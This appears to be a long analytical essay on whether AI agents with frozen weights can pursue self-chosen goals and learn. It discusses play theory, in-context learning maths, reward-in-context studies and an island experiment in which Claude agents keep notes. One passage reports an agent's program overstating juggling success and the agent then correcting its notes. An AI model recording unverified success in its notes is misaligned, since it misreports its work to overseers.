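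An autotelic activity may still have useful results. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Csikszentmihalyi and his students studied chess, rock climbing, freeform dancing to rock music, and surgery. He regarded all but surgery as "unproductive". A surgeon saves lives and can also find operating absorbing in itself. Csikszentmihalyi called activities that people do for a reward "exotelic".

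On this view, an activity can be autotelic without any learning, and doing it only to learn a skill makes it exotelic, because a skill is a future benefit. Someone who practises scales only to become employable is doing something exotelic, even if she set the goal herself and is improving quickly. The same would be true of a robot that chose its goals solely for the skills they would later provide, although roboticists call such agents autotelic.

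Learning can be part of what someone enjoys about an activity, but that does not make it necessary for the activity to be autotelic. Colas and colleagues describe people as exploring for the "mere purpose of experiencing novelty, surprise or learning progress". A climber, for example, may enjoy getting better without any plans for her new ability.

Philosophers of games separate play from learning more sharply. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules against doing so because they make golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia whose inhabitants lack nothing and have no knowledge left to discover, and argued that they would still have games to play. Chu and Schulz, in *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search*, similarly describe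 human play as setting up problems that involve needless effort.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes players who care about winning from striving players, who take up the goal of winning in order to enjoy the struggle. A striving player tries to win while the game lasts but can drop the goal when it ends. She might sensibly leave a strategy guide unread if learning from it would make her so good that the game became dull.

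One objection comes from Csikszentmihalyi's own theory, in which enjoyment and growth are hard to separate. He called deep absorption in an activity "flow". Lion's Roar's *The Man Who Found the Flow* reports his view that flow occurs when a worthwhile goal stretches a person's capacities to their limits. In *The Conditions of Flow*, he adds that competitors seek to realise their potential. If people need ever harder challenges to stay absorbed, an agent that cannot learn should eventually run out of activities to enjoy.

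But stretching a capacity does not always increase it. A chess player can be at the limit of her ability in every game against an equal opponent, even if she is no longer improving. Csikszentmihalyi also says that competition improves the experience only while attention stays mainly on the activity. Growth may often accompany autotelic activity without being the reason for it.

The view is much harder to apply to machines. o3 received no payment for its work on ants and gained no skill from it, so it had no obvious future benefit to pursue. That does not mean it acted for the sake of the activity, since a stone rolling downhill pursues no future benefit either. Its behaviour cannot show why it acted, because two agents can behave identically for different reasons. Its own reports are also poor evidence, because context and wording strongly affected the models' ratings in Szeider's experiments.

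### Foolish goals as an aid to thinking

*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) offers a different explanation of why people invent goals. Chu and colleagues note that people often pursue goals that seem useless even for gaining information. They argue that such goals are valuable because even a foolish or impossible goal contains structured information that supports thinking and planning.

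In a 2023 talk described in MIT School of Science's *What's the point of play?*, Schulz illustrated the idea with the board game Clue. Players have to find out who committed a murder, where, and with which weapon, so before they see any evidence they know that the answer must contain a person, a place and an object. From the problem alone, they know what kind of idea to produce and have a way to judge it. Schulz concluded that play encourages thinking rather than learning.

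The evidence that play builds skills is weak. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on play, kittens raised without toys hunt as well in adulthood as kittens raised with them. How much a young meerkat plays does not predict how well it will later hunt or defend territory. There is also little evidence that pretend play improves children's language or social skills. MIT News quotes Schulz as saying that pretending to fight dragons "won't make you any better at fighting dragons".

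Several experiments show that people will nonetheless put effort into goals they have made up. Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Explore, Exploit, Create*, let 140 adults and 19 children play freely. Both groups invented a wide variety of goals and put effort into reaching them without external reward. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that young children chose actions that took needless effort during play but acted efficiently when they pursued similar goals outside it.

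In another study Schulz described, adults had to fill in a ten-by-ten grid of circles on a screen by clicking on them, and they did this five times. Some went line by line, while others made patterns and changed their approach from one grid to the next. Those who took longest reported having the most fun, although everyone received the same payment. These results suggest that people enjoy making a task more complicated, but they do not show that doing so improved anyone's thinking, which is the more important part of the theory.

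They don't rule out learning as a purpose of play either. Schulz's team also asked three- and four-year-olds to work out how many marbles were in a closed box. The children played with the box longer when the possible numbers were close together, which made the question harder. The encyclopedia describes 11-month-old babies who banged toys that had appeared to pass through a wall but dropped toys that had appeared to float. In both cases, the children's play suited what they had yet to find out.

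Thinking is also hard to separate from learning. Chu and colleagues say that people can use goals to discover ideas beyond their prior knowledge. Someone who discovers such an idea and remembers it has learned something. If she forgets it and nobody else has a record, the benefit ends with the thought. Chu and colleagues answer that other people can take up the ideas and adapt them over generations, whatever the original motive.

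Schulz's example is cryptography, which she traces to attempts to prove that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays. That overstates the case, since ciphers are far older than the authorship dispute. But William Friedman, a founder of American codebreaking, began by working with people who were looking for Bacon's ciphers in Shakespeare. Their search failed, but the techniques were still useful to others.

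o3's ant project fits this account rather well. The goal of improving the search algorithm gave o3 something to test its ideas against. Any later benefit depends on somebody reading the log or the database. Qwen3-4B's leap-year checker is a weaker example, because a routine exercise requires little new thinking. In any case, Chu and colleagues are explaining what invented goals are good for. One could accept their explanation and still hold any of the other views about what "autotelic" means.

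### Reasons and functions

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions. One is why a child is chasing an imaginary monster around the kitchen, and the child's reason is "because it's fun". The other is why evolution produced animals that enjoy such things. The encyclopedia gives several possible functions of play, including practice, social bonding and displaying fitness to potential mates, and the child does not need to know about any of them.

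*For a science of layered mechanisms* similarly distinguishes goals from "pseudo-goals". A heating system may be designed to keep a room at 20 degrees and to waste as little fuel as possible. The target temperature is a true goal, because the system represents it and acts to reduce the difference between it and the actual temperature. Saving fuel is only a pseudo-goal, because the designer had it in mind but nothing in the system represents it.

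Learning could be a function of human goal-setting in this way without being anyone's reason for setting a goal. Colas and colleagues make a related point about skill discovery, which they say evolved even though people do not direct it at any specific future task. The same may be true of persistence. Chu found that adults and children stuck with goals they had chosen even when they had easier alternatives. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that such attachment helps people allocate mental resources, protect a goal from interference and stay motivated when rewards are distant. A person who insists on finishing a jigsaw puzzle is probably not thinking about these advantages.

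The distinction also applies to robots. If a robot draws its goals at random, its designer wants it to acquire skills, but the robot represents only its current goal, such as getting a block into a corner. Learning is the function of its goal-setting but plays no part in its choices. A robot that chooses goals by calculating its learning progress also represents that progress, so learning is closer to being one of its reasons, as far as a robot can have reasons.

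o3's project had neither feature. Nothing in the scaffold measured learning progress, and the project could not serve the function of improving o3's weights. The most plausible explanation is that o3's ability to invent projects was a by-product of training for other purposes. The encyclopedia mentions a similar theory of play in animals. Dolphins blow nets of bubbles to catch fish, and they may go on blowing bubbles when there are no fish around.

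Behaviour can be play even if it is a by-product. The dolphin is playing if it blows bubbles for the sake of it, even though the behaviour evolved for hunting. Likewise, o3's activity could have been done for its own sake even though it had no learning function. But the lack of a learning function removes one reason to believe that it was, since there is no evolutionary or engineering account in which o3 came to enjoy such projects because doing them improved its skills.

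### A musician, an expert and a frozen model

Clive Wearing, an English conductor and musicologist, lost almost all ability to form new conscious memories after a brain infection in 1985. His wife, Deborah Wearing, in *Forever Today* (2005), and the neurologist Oliver Sacks, in *The Abyss* (2007), report that he repeatedly believed he had just woken up. He could still play the piano, read music and conduct. The music absorbed him while it lasted, but he became disoriented again soon after it stopped.

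His playing seems clearly autotelic in Csikszentmihalyi's sense. He was very unlikely to be playing for a benefit he would remember, and his absorption suggests that he valued the activity. He was also pursuing a goal, since to finish a phrase, a musician has to know where it is going. His case is good evidence that an activity can be worthwhile to someone who will not remember it.

Wearing's case is weaker evidence about learning, because amnesia often leaves some forms of learning intact. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that Henry Molaison, who also had severe memory loss, got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. Wearing may have been able to improve at the piano in the same way. An imaginary musician who couldn't learn motor skills either would be closer to a frozen model. Most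 people would probably still say that he played for the sake of playing. They might be less sure about calling him an autotelic agent in the roboticists' sense, because he could never add a piece to his repertoire.

Suppose a chess player reached her peak at 30 and has played at the same strength for 20 years, but still chooses her openings and looks forward to her games. A goal sampler guided by learning progress would have dropped chess long ago, so learning progress cannot be all that motivates her. A definition of autotelic activity that required current improvement would exclude her chess, which seems wrong. Her chess would qualify if the definition required only the ability to improve, because she could still learn a new opening and remember it next week.

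A frozen model is like her in that its skill stays level, but its weights would not retain the new opening. The imaginary musician is a closer comparison in this respect, but a worse one when it comes to motive. People readily assume that a musician cares about his music because they know what it is like to care about something, but they have no such basis for judging whether o3 cares about what it does.

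These cases suggest that some of the dispute is about what the word "autotelic" describes. Csikszentmihalyi mainly applied it to experiences, though he also wrote of autotelic personalities, people who can enjoy almost any activity. An experience can be complete in itself even if it changes nothing. Roboticists apply the word to agents, usually ones that develop over a long period. One can consistently say that the imaginary musician's playing is autotelic but that he is not an autotelic learner.

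### Motivation and learning as separate gaps

Research on creativity also treats motivation and learning as separate. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that agents built on language models can produce creative results but lack much of what makes a process creative. They identify three gaps: no intrinsic motivation, no continual learning from experience, and no intentionality or personality.

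A lack of intrinsic motivation and a lack of continual learning have different remedies. For Franceschelli and Musolesi, an intrinsically motivated agent would be interested in the task itself, or would choose and reframe tasks to make them more enjoyable. They regard the curiosity rewards of reinforcement learning as only an approximation of this. Continual learning requires that past experience shape how the agent deals with future experience. They argue that retrieved documents and saved tools do not achieve this, because an unchanged model still processes them. An engineer could therefore fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, a model that updated its weights every night on assigned work would learn without choosing anything, and a model with a real interest in its projects might still forget each of them.

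Franceschelli and Musolesi do see a connection, since they trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness and cite an argument that consciousness requires continual learning. If that argument is right, a frozen model could not have the kind of motivation Csikszentmihalyi described, and the two gaps would be linked. But the argument is contested, and the case of Wearing, who was plainly conscious, shows that consciousness does not depend on keeping new conscious memories.

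Their claim that agents work only on external inputs also needs some qualification. o3 did receive a prompt and a scaffold that kept calling it, but nobody told it to choose ants. Sigaud and colleagues explicitly allow a teacher to influence an autotelic agent's goals, so a suggestive prompt does not by itself disqualify an agent, though it makes it harder to tell how much of the choice was the agent's own.

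The table shows what each position requires and how it applies to the three cases. The account of goals as an aid to thinking does not define "autotelic", so the table includes it as a test of whether invented goals are useful.

| Position | What it requires | Is lasting learning necessary? | Musician with amnesia | Expert who no longer improves | o3's ant project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection is enough | The agent selects goals that it can represent and check | No | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it in part, since o3 could not run its program |
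| Mastery is part of the meaning | The agent sets its own goals and is able to get better at reaching them | Yes | Meets it if he can still acquire skills | Meets it, because she can still learn | Does not meet it through the weights |
| The activity is its own reward | The agent's reason for acting lies in the activity | No | Meets it | Meets it if she plays for the sake of playing | Unknown |
| Invented goals aid thinking | The goal helps the agent produce and judge ideas or plans | No, but later use depends on someone keeping the ideas | Meets it while he can keep the goal in mind | Meets it | Meets it during the session |

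## Does learning within the context window count as learning?

In the ant project, the earlier work in o3's context shaped what o3 did later. If that counts as learning, even those who think autotelic activity requires learning might have to accept that the project was autotelic while it lasted.

A language-model agent follows a policy π_θ(a | h), the probability that it takes action a given the history h. The history is the record in the context window of the agent's observations, its actions and the result of each attempt. Freezing the weights θ fixes the policy, but h grows with each attempt, and a fixed policy can choose better actions when it has more information.

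### A recipe with twelve possibilities

The following hypothetical example resembles the alchemy game of Molinaro and colleagues. An agent has four ingredients and must find the one ordered pair of different ingredients that fills a flask. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs, each equally likely to be correct.

An agent that guesses without any memory has a 1 in 12 chance each time, so it needs 12 attempts on average. If it can read its past failures and never repeats one, it is equally likely to find the right pair on any of the 12 attempts, so it needs (1 + 12)/2 = 6.5 on average. Once it has found the right pair, it needs one attempt for as long as the record stays in the context, but after a context reset it has to search from the beginning again.

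| What the agent can read | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 1/12 | 12 |
| Its five most recent failures | Rises from 1/12 to 1/7 | 8.25 |
| All its failures | Rises from 1/12 to 1 | 6.5 |
| The successful pair | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing at first after a reset, then all its new failures | Rises from 1/12 to 1 | 6.5 |

The second row shows the effect of a context window that is too small. The average number of attempts is (12 + 11 + 10 + 9 + 8)/12 + (7/12) × 7 = 8.25. The first term is the average number of attempts the agent makes among its first five. The second term covers the 7 in 12 chance that all five fail. From then on, the agent always chooses among seven pairs, so it needs seven more attempts on average.

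The agent's strategy of avoiding pairs that failed and repeating one that worked was in the weights from the start. But the agent can only have got the recipe from its own attempts, because an experimenter could pick the recipe at random long after training had ended.

Following a fixed rule does not rule out learning. The learning robot with its block follows one too, if its update procedure counts as part of the rule. An engineer could write the robot and its updates together as one unchanging function that takes everything that has happened to the robot so far and gives its next action. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines every agent this way, as a function from histories to probabilities of actions.

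The two agents store the effects of experience in different places. After an update, the robot's improvement is in its weights, so it can delete the record of its pushes and still push better, whereas the language model has to keep its record to keep its improvement.

### An equivalent change of weights

Some researchers have argued that a language model, in a sense, changes its weights when it reads a prompt. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

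A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different tokens (pieces of text), and a feedforward network processes the result. Let x be the token that the block is working on, C the rest of the context, and W the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The attention layer outputs the vector A(C, x) when the context is present and A(x) when it is not. According to the theorem, a block that has the context and the weights W gives exactly the same output as a block that lacks the context but has the weights W + ΔW, where

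ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖ is the length of the vector A(x). The proof is short. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the denominator cancels:

(W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(x) + W[A(C, x) − A(x)] = W A(C, x).

The rest of the feedforward network therefore receives the same input in both cases. The update ΔW has rank one because it is the product of a single column and a single row. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

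The formula requires A(x) to be nonzero, and in this simple version the attention layer's output must go straight into W. Real transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Dherin and colleagues extend the theorem to a stack of blocks with skip connections by also changing a bias (a vector the network adds to its output) in each block.

An earlier version of their work covered only the last token and the first block. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended that version to every token position, to every block, and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation that most language models use. For position i, their update is

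ΔW_i = W(g_i − f) fᵀ / ‖f‖²,

where g_i is the full input to the feedforward network with the context and f is the input without it. Each position has its own update. The result covers one step of text generation, whereas an agent's answer usually takes many.

A small example shows why the update cannot serve as a memory. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and that for some token A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then ΔW has a 1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, and W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), matching the effect of the context. For another token with A(x′) = (0, 1), the same ΔW has no effect, so the block would process the token as if there were no context, even if the context contained something important about it. Reproducing the effect of the context on this token requires a new ΔW.

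The computer never calculates these updates. It runs the attention layer over the context as usual, and W stays the same in memory, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the updates "implicit". If the scaffold deletes the context, no ΔW remains.

The theorem also applies to more than learning. It holds for any prompt, including one with no examples or feedback, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. The equivalence therefore shows that a context can have the same effect as a weight change, but it gives no reason to think the change is an improvement.

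Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence of improvement in small transformers trained on linear regression, where the model must infer a linear rule from example pairs of inputs and outputs. As the number of examples grew, the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. The researchers also express the implicit updates as steps of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, but acknowledge that this form alone means little because one can write any sequence of additive changes that way.

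They also tried to make the update permanent by fitting a single matrix, a "thought patch", that approximated the updates they had calculated for up to 100 different inputs. With enough inputs, the patch also worked fairly well on new ones. A system that saved such a patch would keep something from its context, but its weights would no longer be frozen. The test used a one-block transformer on linear regression, which is much simpler than an agent working on a project.

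### Definitions that include it and definitions that do not

In machine learning, "learning" has traditionally meant adjusting a model's weights to fit data. By that definition, the agent with the recipe has not learned anything, because its weights have not changed.

Other definitions don't involve weights. One of the best known is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A procedure learns in this sense if, given enough random examples, it is highly likely to produce a predictor that makes few errors on further examples from the same source. More formally, the error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for small ε and δ chosen in advance. The predictor can be a new set of weights or an old set together with a prompt full of examples.

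de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, is wary of inferring too much from correct answers, because a model that deduces an answer has not necessarily learned anything. In-context learning does not explicitly encode what the model observes, and the model relies on its prior knowledge and whatever examples it receives. Even so, de Wynter argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, and that only experiments can show what kind. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, the experiments tested four models on nine families of formal tasks with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased. This is the pattern one would expect from a learner in the PAC sense, but that sense doesn't require the learner to remember anything after the test.

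Abel and colleagues define learning in terms of behaviour, relative to a set of simpler agents they call a basis. A learning rule picks one member of the basis for each history. An agent learns if we can describe its behaviour as switching between members in response to experience. If it never settles on one member, it is a continual learner.

Whether a frozen model learns therefore depends on the basis. Suppose each member of the basis ignores the history and picks at random from a fixed list of pairs. The agent with the recipe starts out behaving like the member with all 12 pairs on its list, switches to one with 11 pairs after the first failure, and eventually settles on the member with only the correct pair. Relative to this basis, it learns and then stops learning. But if each member is a complete language model with its own weights that can read the whole history, the frozen agent is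 the same member throughout and never searches.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for any agent, there are infinitely many bases it can be described as searching through, which might seem to make their definition empty. They reply that any definition of continual learning probably needs an arbitrary point of reference, and that in practice a system's design usually suggests a natural one. For example, when they use a neural network's possible weight settings as the basis, their definition agrees with the traditional one.

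The definition doesn't require memory either. Suppose the scaffold clears the agent's context after every 50 attempts. The agent finds the recipe, loses it and starts searching again, so it never settles on one of the simple policies. Relative to those policies it is a continual learner, even though it is no better off after a thousand attempts than after fifty. The definition is useful for describing adaptation, but judging whether an agent is accumulating skills requires a stricter standard. One such standard is lasting learning, a change in what the agent can do that survives a context reset.

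### Retrieval or acquisition

Another doubt is whether the examples in a prompt teach the model anything new or only help it use what it learned in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning an exciting new type of learning, but explains it as activating the right part of the knowledge in the model's parameters. On that account, three translated sentences in a prompt show the model that the task is translation, but its knowledge of French comes from training.

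There is some evidence for both sides. Dherin and colleagues cite two experiments. In the first, from 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. The models did only slightly worse, which suggests that they used the examples mainly to recognise the task. In the second, a later experiment by Wei and colleagues, larger models did begin to follow deliberately switched labels. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) takes the middle position that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training data but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

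Retrieval plausibly explains how the agent with the recipe knows the strategy of not repeating failures, but it cannot explain how the agent knows which pair works, because that fact was not in its training. Much of what an agent with its own goals would need to know for a long project is also absent from training, such as which command fails on a particular computer or which shelf holds the red blocks.

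### Do models learn from rewards in context?

Reinforcement learning requires more than picking up facts, because the agent has to do more of what earned a high reward and less of what did not. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can do this with no change to their weights. They gave each response a numerical reward and included all the model's earlier responses and rewards in the next prompt. The responses improved as the context grew, even when the same model generated the rewards. This is close to what an autotelic agent does when it scores its own attempts.

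A model may improve after receiving rewards without the rewards causing the improvement. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by altering the rewards. Qwen-3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, repeatedly attempted tasks from two programming benchmarks and from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each prompt contained up to ten of the model's earlier attempts. In one condition, the attempts carried their true rewards. In the others, the researchers inverted the rewards so that the best attempts scored worst, replaced the rewards with random numbers, or left them out.

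The model did clearly better with its earlier attempts in the prompt than with an empty context, so the improvement that Song and colleagues described is real. But the rewards had little effect. Inverting them made the results slightly worse on the programming tasks, and randomizing or removing them made almost no difference.

Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the attempts did not help in 213. In another 133, they helped, but true rewards were no better than random or inverted ones. True rewards beat both alternatives in only 14 cases, or 3.9 per cent. This figure may be somewhat low because they counted ties against true rewards, and ties are likely on short problems that a model can solve completely in more than one condition.

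A further test suggests that the models mostly imitate. When Qwen-3.5-9B was given only the programming problem, 16.3 per cent of its programs happened to match one of ten earlier attempts. When it was also given the attempts, without their rewards, the share rose to 34.3 per cent. The share that matched the lowest-scoring attempt also rose, from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent, and adding the true rewards lowered it only to 2.5 per cent. Attempts with shuffled or corrupted text helped about as much as real ones, provided they came from a relevant task.

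Imitation is a serious problem for an agent that has to learn from failure. In the recipe example, every attempt before the last is a failure, so copying an earlier attempt is always a mistake. Suppose that, after its first attempt, the agent repeats an old failure half the time and otherwise tries a new pair. It has to try 6.5 different pairs on average. The first takes one attempt and each of the others takes an average of two, so the agent needs 1 + 5.5 × 2 = 12 attempts on average, which is no better than guessing with no memory.

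These results may not generalise far. A capable model can often see that a program is wrong by reading it, in which case a score adds little, but it needs feedback to learn whether two ingredients will work. Kwon and colleagues also tested small and mid-sized models on raw records of attempts, without asking the models to summarise what had gone wrong.

The alchemy game gives mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect test score would be very hard to achieve without using the feedback, but GPT-5.4 often seemed to ignore it. So some frozen models can learn from results in context, but a given model may not do so when it chooses its own goals.

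It is also unclear how well learning within the context window works over long periods. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should never stop learning. They accept that one can in principle treat a context as a continual learning rule, with the text as an internal state that each new observation changes. They leave open whether a finite window can support exploration and credit assignment (working out which of many earlier actions led to a result).

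### When old goals get in the way

An agent that sets its own goals will probably pursue several in one context, and the record of one goal can interfere with the next. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of interference in small transformers they trained themselves. Each prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the model had to predict another value of the quadratic function.

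The error was generally larger when more linear examples came first. Additional quadratic examples reduced it, but each helped less than the one before. Models trained on linear functions and then on quadratic ones recovered fastest, while models trained on both in random order recovered least. Rød and colleagues caution that these results do not translate directly into numbers for large language models.

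They also describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues with the chat model Vicuna-13B. The model answered questions about short stories perfectly when each story had its own context, but accuracy fell to about 75 per cent with eight stories in one context. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but removing the oldest ones kept performance stable. Newer models are probably far more accurate with eight short stories, but an agent's record of its work can be thousands of times longer.

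Information in a context can therefore become much less useful before it disappears. Removing old material reduces the interference but also removes whatever the agent learned from that material.

### The closed loop inside one context

With frozen weights, an agent's goals and competence can affect each other only through its history, h. The agent picks a goal, g ~ π_θ(· | h), and its attempt adds new entries to h. Its competence is its success rate given h, so each new entry can change it. The agent then picks its next goal based on the updated history.

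| Condition | Can a single context meet it? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets a goal and can tell whether it has reached it | Yes, if the environment or a tool reports the result | While the goal and the result are in the window |
| Pursuing the goal changes competence | Yes, if the model makes use of its results | Until the record leaves the window or other material interferes with it |
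| Changed competence changes the next goal | Yes in principle, but models often fail to do it | As long as the change in competence lasts |
| Competence survives a context reset | No | Not applicable |

GPT-5 kept making the same easy potion in the alchemy game, which shows how the third condition can fail. Its success affected its choice of goal, but in a way that stopped it from learning more. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to a closed loop, but the experiment doesn't show whether it moved on to new potions because it had mastered the earlier ones.

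How long such a loop can run depends on the size of the window. Suppose a window holds 200,000 tokens, each attempt takes 500, and the scaffold drops the oldest attempts to make room for new ones. The agent can then see its last 400 attempts. If it looks for one two-ingredient recipe after another, at an average of 6.5 attempts each, the window will hold about 400/6.5 ≈ 60 solved recipes. The agent becomes steadily more competent over the first 400 attempts. After that, it loses an old recipe about as often as it finds a new one, so it can keep discovering recipes indefinitely but will never know more than about 60 at a time, and it will lose all of them if the scaffold clears the window.

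## What changes when the agent keeps written notes?

An agent that writes down a recipe can still use it after a context reset. In the earlier example with 12 possible pairs of ingredients, an agent that wrote down the right pair needs one attempt the next day instead of an average of 6.5. But a wrong note also survives the reset. If the agent wrote that the right pair does not work, and trusts the note, it will try the other 11 pairs and never fill the flask.

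Written notes are text that the agent or its scaffold stores outside the model and later puts back into the context. Qwen3-4B kept such notes in the experiment by Nachkov and colleagues, but nobody measured whether the notes made it more competent. Several experiments from 2026 measured this. In one, agents chose their own activities and then took tests. In two others, the designers had agents practise on tasks the agents invented, in order to produce useful notes.

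### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* follows thirteen agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone for thirty hours on its own copy of a simulated island. The agents perceived the island as text and acted through six commands, including jump, place and throw. The island had flat-topped hills of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Under a hidden rule, the rock created new cubes if it landed hard enough.

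The scaffold opened each session with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the scaffold cleared the agent's context and returned the island to its starting state, so only a folder of files survived.

Resetting the island every hour makes the results easier to interpret. The cubes went back to their original places, so the agents, unlike Claude in Ou's experiment, had no earlier structures to build on, and their earlier hours could affect later ones only through the files. The researchers also had a practical reason to clear the context. Agents kept in one long session, with software summarising the older material, became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

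Each agent had two main files. One was a log of events that the agent could add to but not edit. The other held facts and techniques, with instructions to rewrite any belief that turned out to be false. At the start of each session, the scaffold put the full second file into the prompt, along with a one-line summary of every event in the log.

The setup prompted the agents to take notes. The system prompt included a warning that they would forget anything not saved in the folder, the files came with advice on writing useful entries, and the agents received a request for an update five minutes before each reset. Another file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things.

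To see how much that description mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the agents don't seem to have needed a curious persona to find things to do. However, five runs could easily miss a moderate effect. These agents still had the note files with their instructions, so the comparison does not show what they would have written down unprompted.

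### Towers, juggling and signs of play

The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with cubes, threw cubes through the ring as if it were a basketball hoop, and bowled with the rock. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. All thirteen started from the same state, but they went on to do different things. Agent 12 never went onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes.

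One episode shows an agent correcting its own measure of success. In hour 22, agent 10 set out to juggle two cubes. Its program reported ten successful cycles, so the agent recorded this in its notes and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty cycles, which the program reported as complete after 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to rise and fall. The agent realised that its program had been grabbing most of the cubes back just after releasing them. It added a pause, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds, and corrected its notes.

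The island agent had what Colas and colleagues would call a faulty goal-achievement function, and it repaired it. It found the error only because it chose to attempt a longer version of something it had already recorded as done. In the ant project, o3 could not make such a repair because it had no way to run its program.

The researchers looked for four signs of play, drawn from philosophers and from biologists who study animals: rules and challenges the agent sets itself, activities that recur with variation, make-believe, and goals the agent holds lightly. To compare models, they had Claude Opus 5 read three runs at a time, one each from Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with the model names removed. It scored every episode from 0 to 100 on each sign, using examples of human play as reference points. For example, a person who decides that a ball must bounce exactly three times before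 each shot at a target would score 50 for self-imposed rules. Over the first ten hours, the Opus agents accumulated about five times the score of the Haiku agents on each sign.

Those totals add up the scores of all episodes, so an agent with more episodes gets a higher total even if each episode is no more playful. In a separate analysis, a language model read each thirty-hour run separately and listed every episode with at least one of the signs. It found an average of 38 episodes per agent for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Neither analysis used human raters. The signs also concern behaviour, and *Is this machine playing?* leaves open whether the agents enjoyed anything. An agent that drops a goal easily may be playing or just inconsistent.

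### Four tests of what the agents had learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers assigned each agent four goals, with one hour and a fresh island for each goal. They assigned the same goals to thirteen agents that had the same model but empty notes. None of the thirty-hour agents had known what the tests would be.

| Assigned goal | Agents with thirty hours of notes | Agents with empty notes |
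|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

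The samples are small. If the notes made no difference to who built more than two towers, a gap as large as 8 to 2 would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. But the notes helped on three of the four goals, and the gap in objects on the Spire is large. Since both groups had the same weights and every test began with an empty context, the difference must have come from the files. The improvement survived a reset, so it counts as lasting learning.

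Much of the advantage came from saving time. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so a third requires the trick with the rock. One agent with empty notes discovered that trick during the test, after finishing two towers and going exploring, and went on to complete five. Notes didn't help with the tallest column, perhaps because an agent can probably learn to stack cubes well within the hour without them.

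The best evidence that particular notes mattered comes from deleting them. The researchers chose three agents, erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's files, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

When Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, its tower count fell from six to two, the number the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals stayed about the same. When Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump, which sends a cube much higher, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. Yet it got more objects onto the Spire when it was free to climb, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. A true note can therefore make an agent worse at a task if it leads the agent to use a technique that suits a different task.

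Because only the text differed, these experiments are good evidence of cause and effect. They are weaker evidence about how often notes have such effects, since the researchers selected the three agents and the five runs repeated the same agent's history each time.

### Beliefs that stop an agent from finding out

Agent 7 had wrongly written in its notes that the Place command could not stack cubes reliably and that it should build towers by throwing cubes instead. After the researchers removed this advice, the agent built significantly taller columns.

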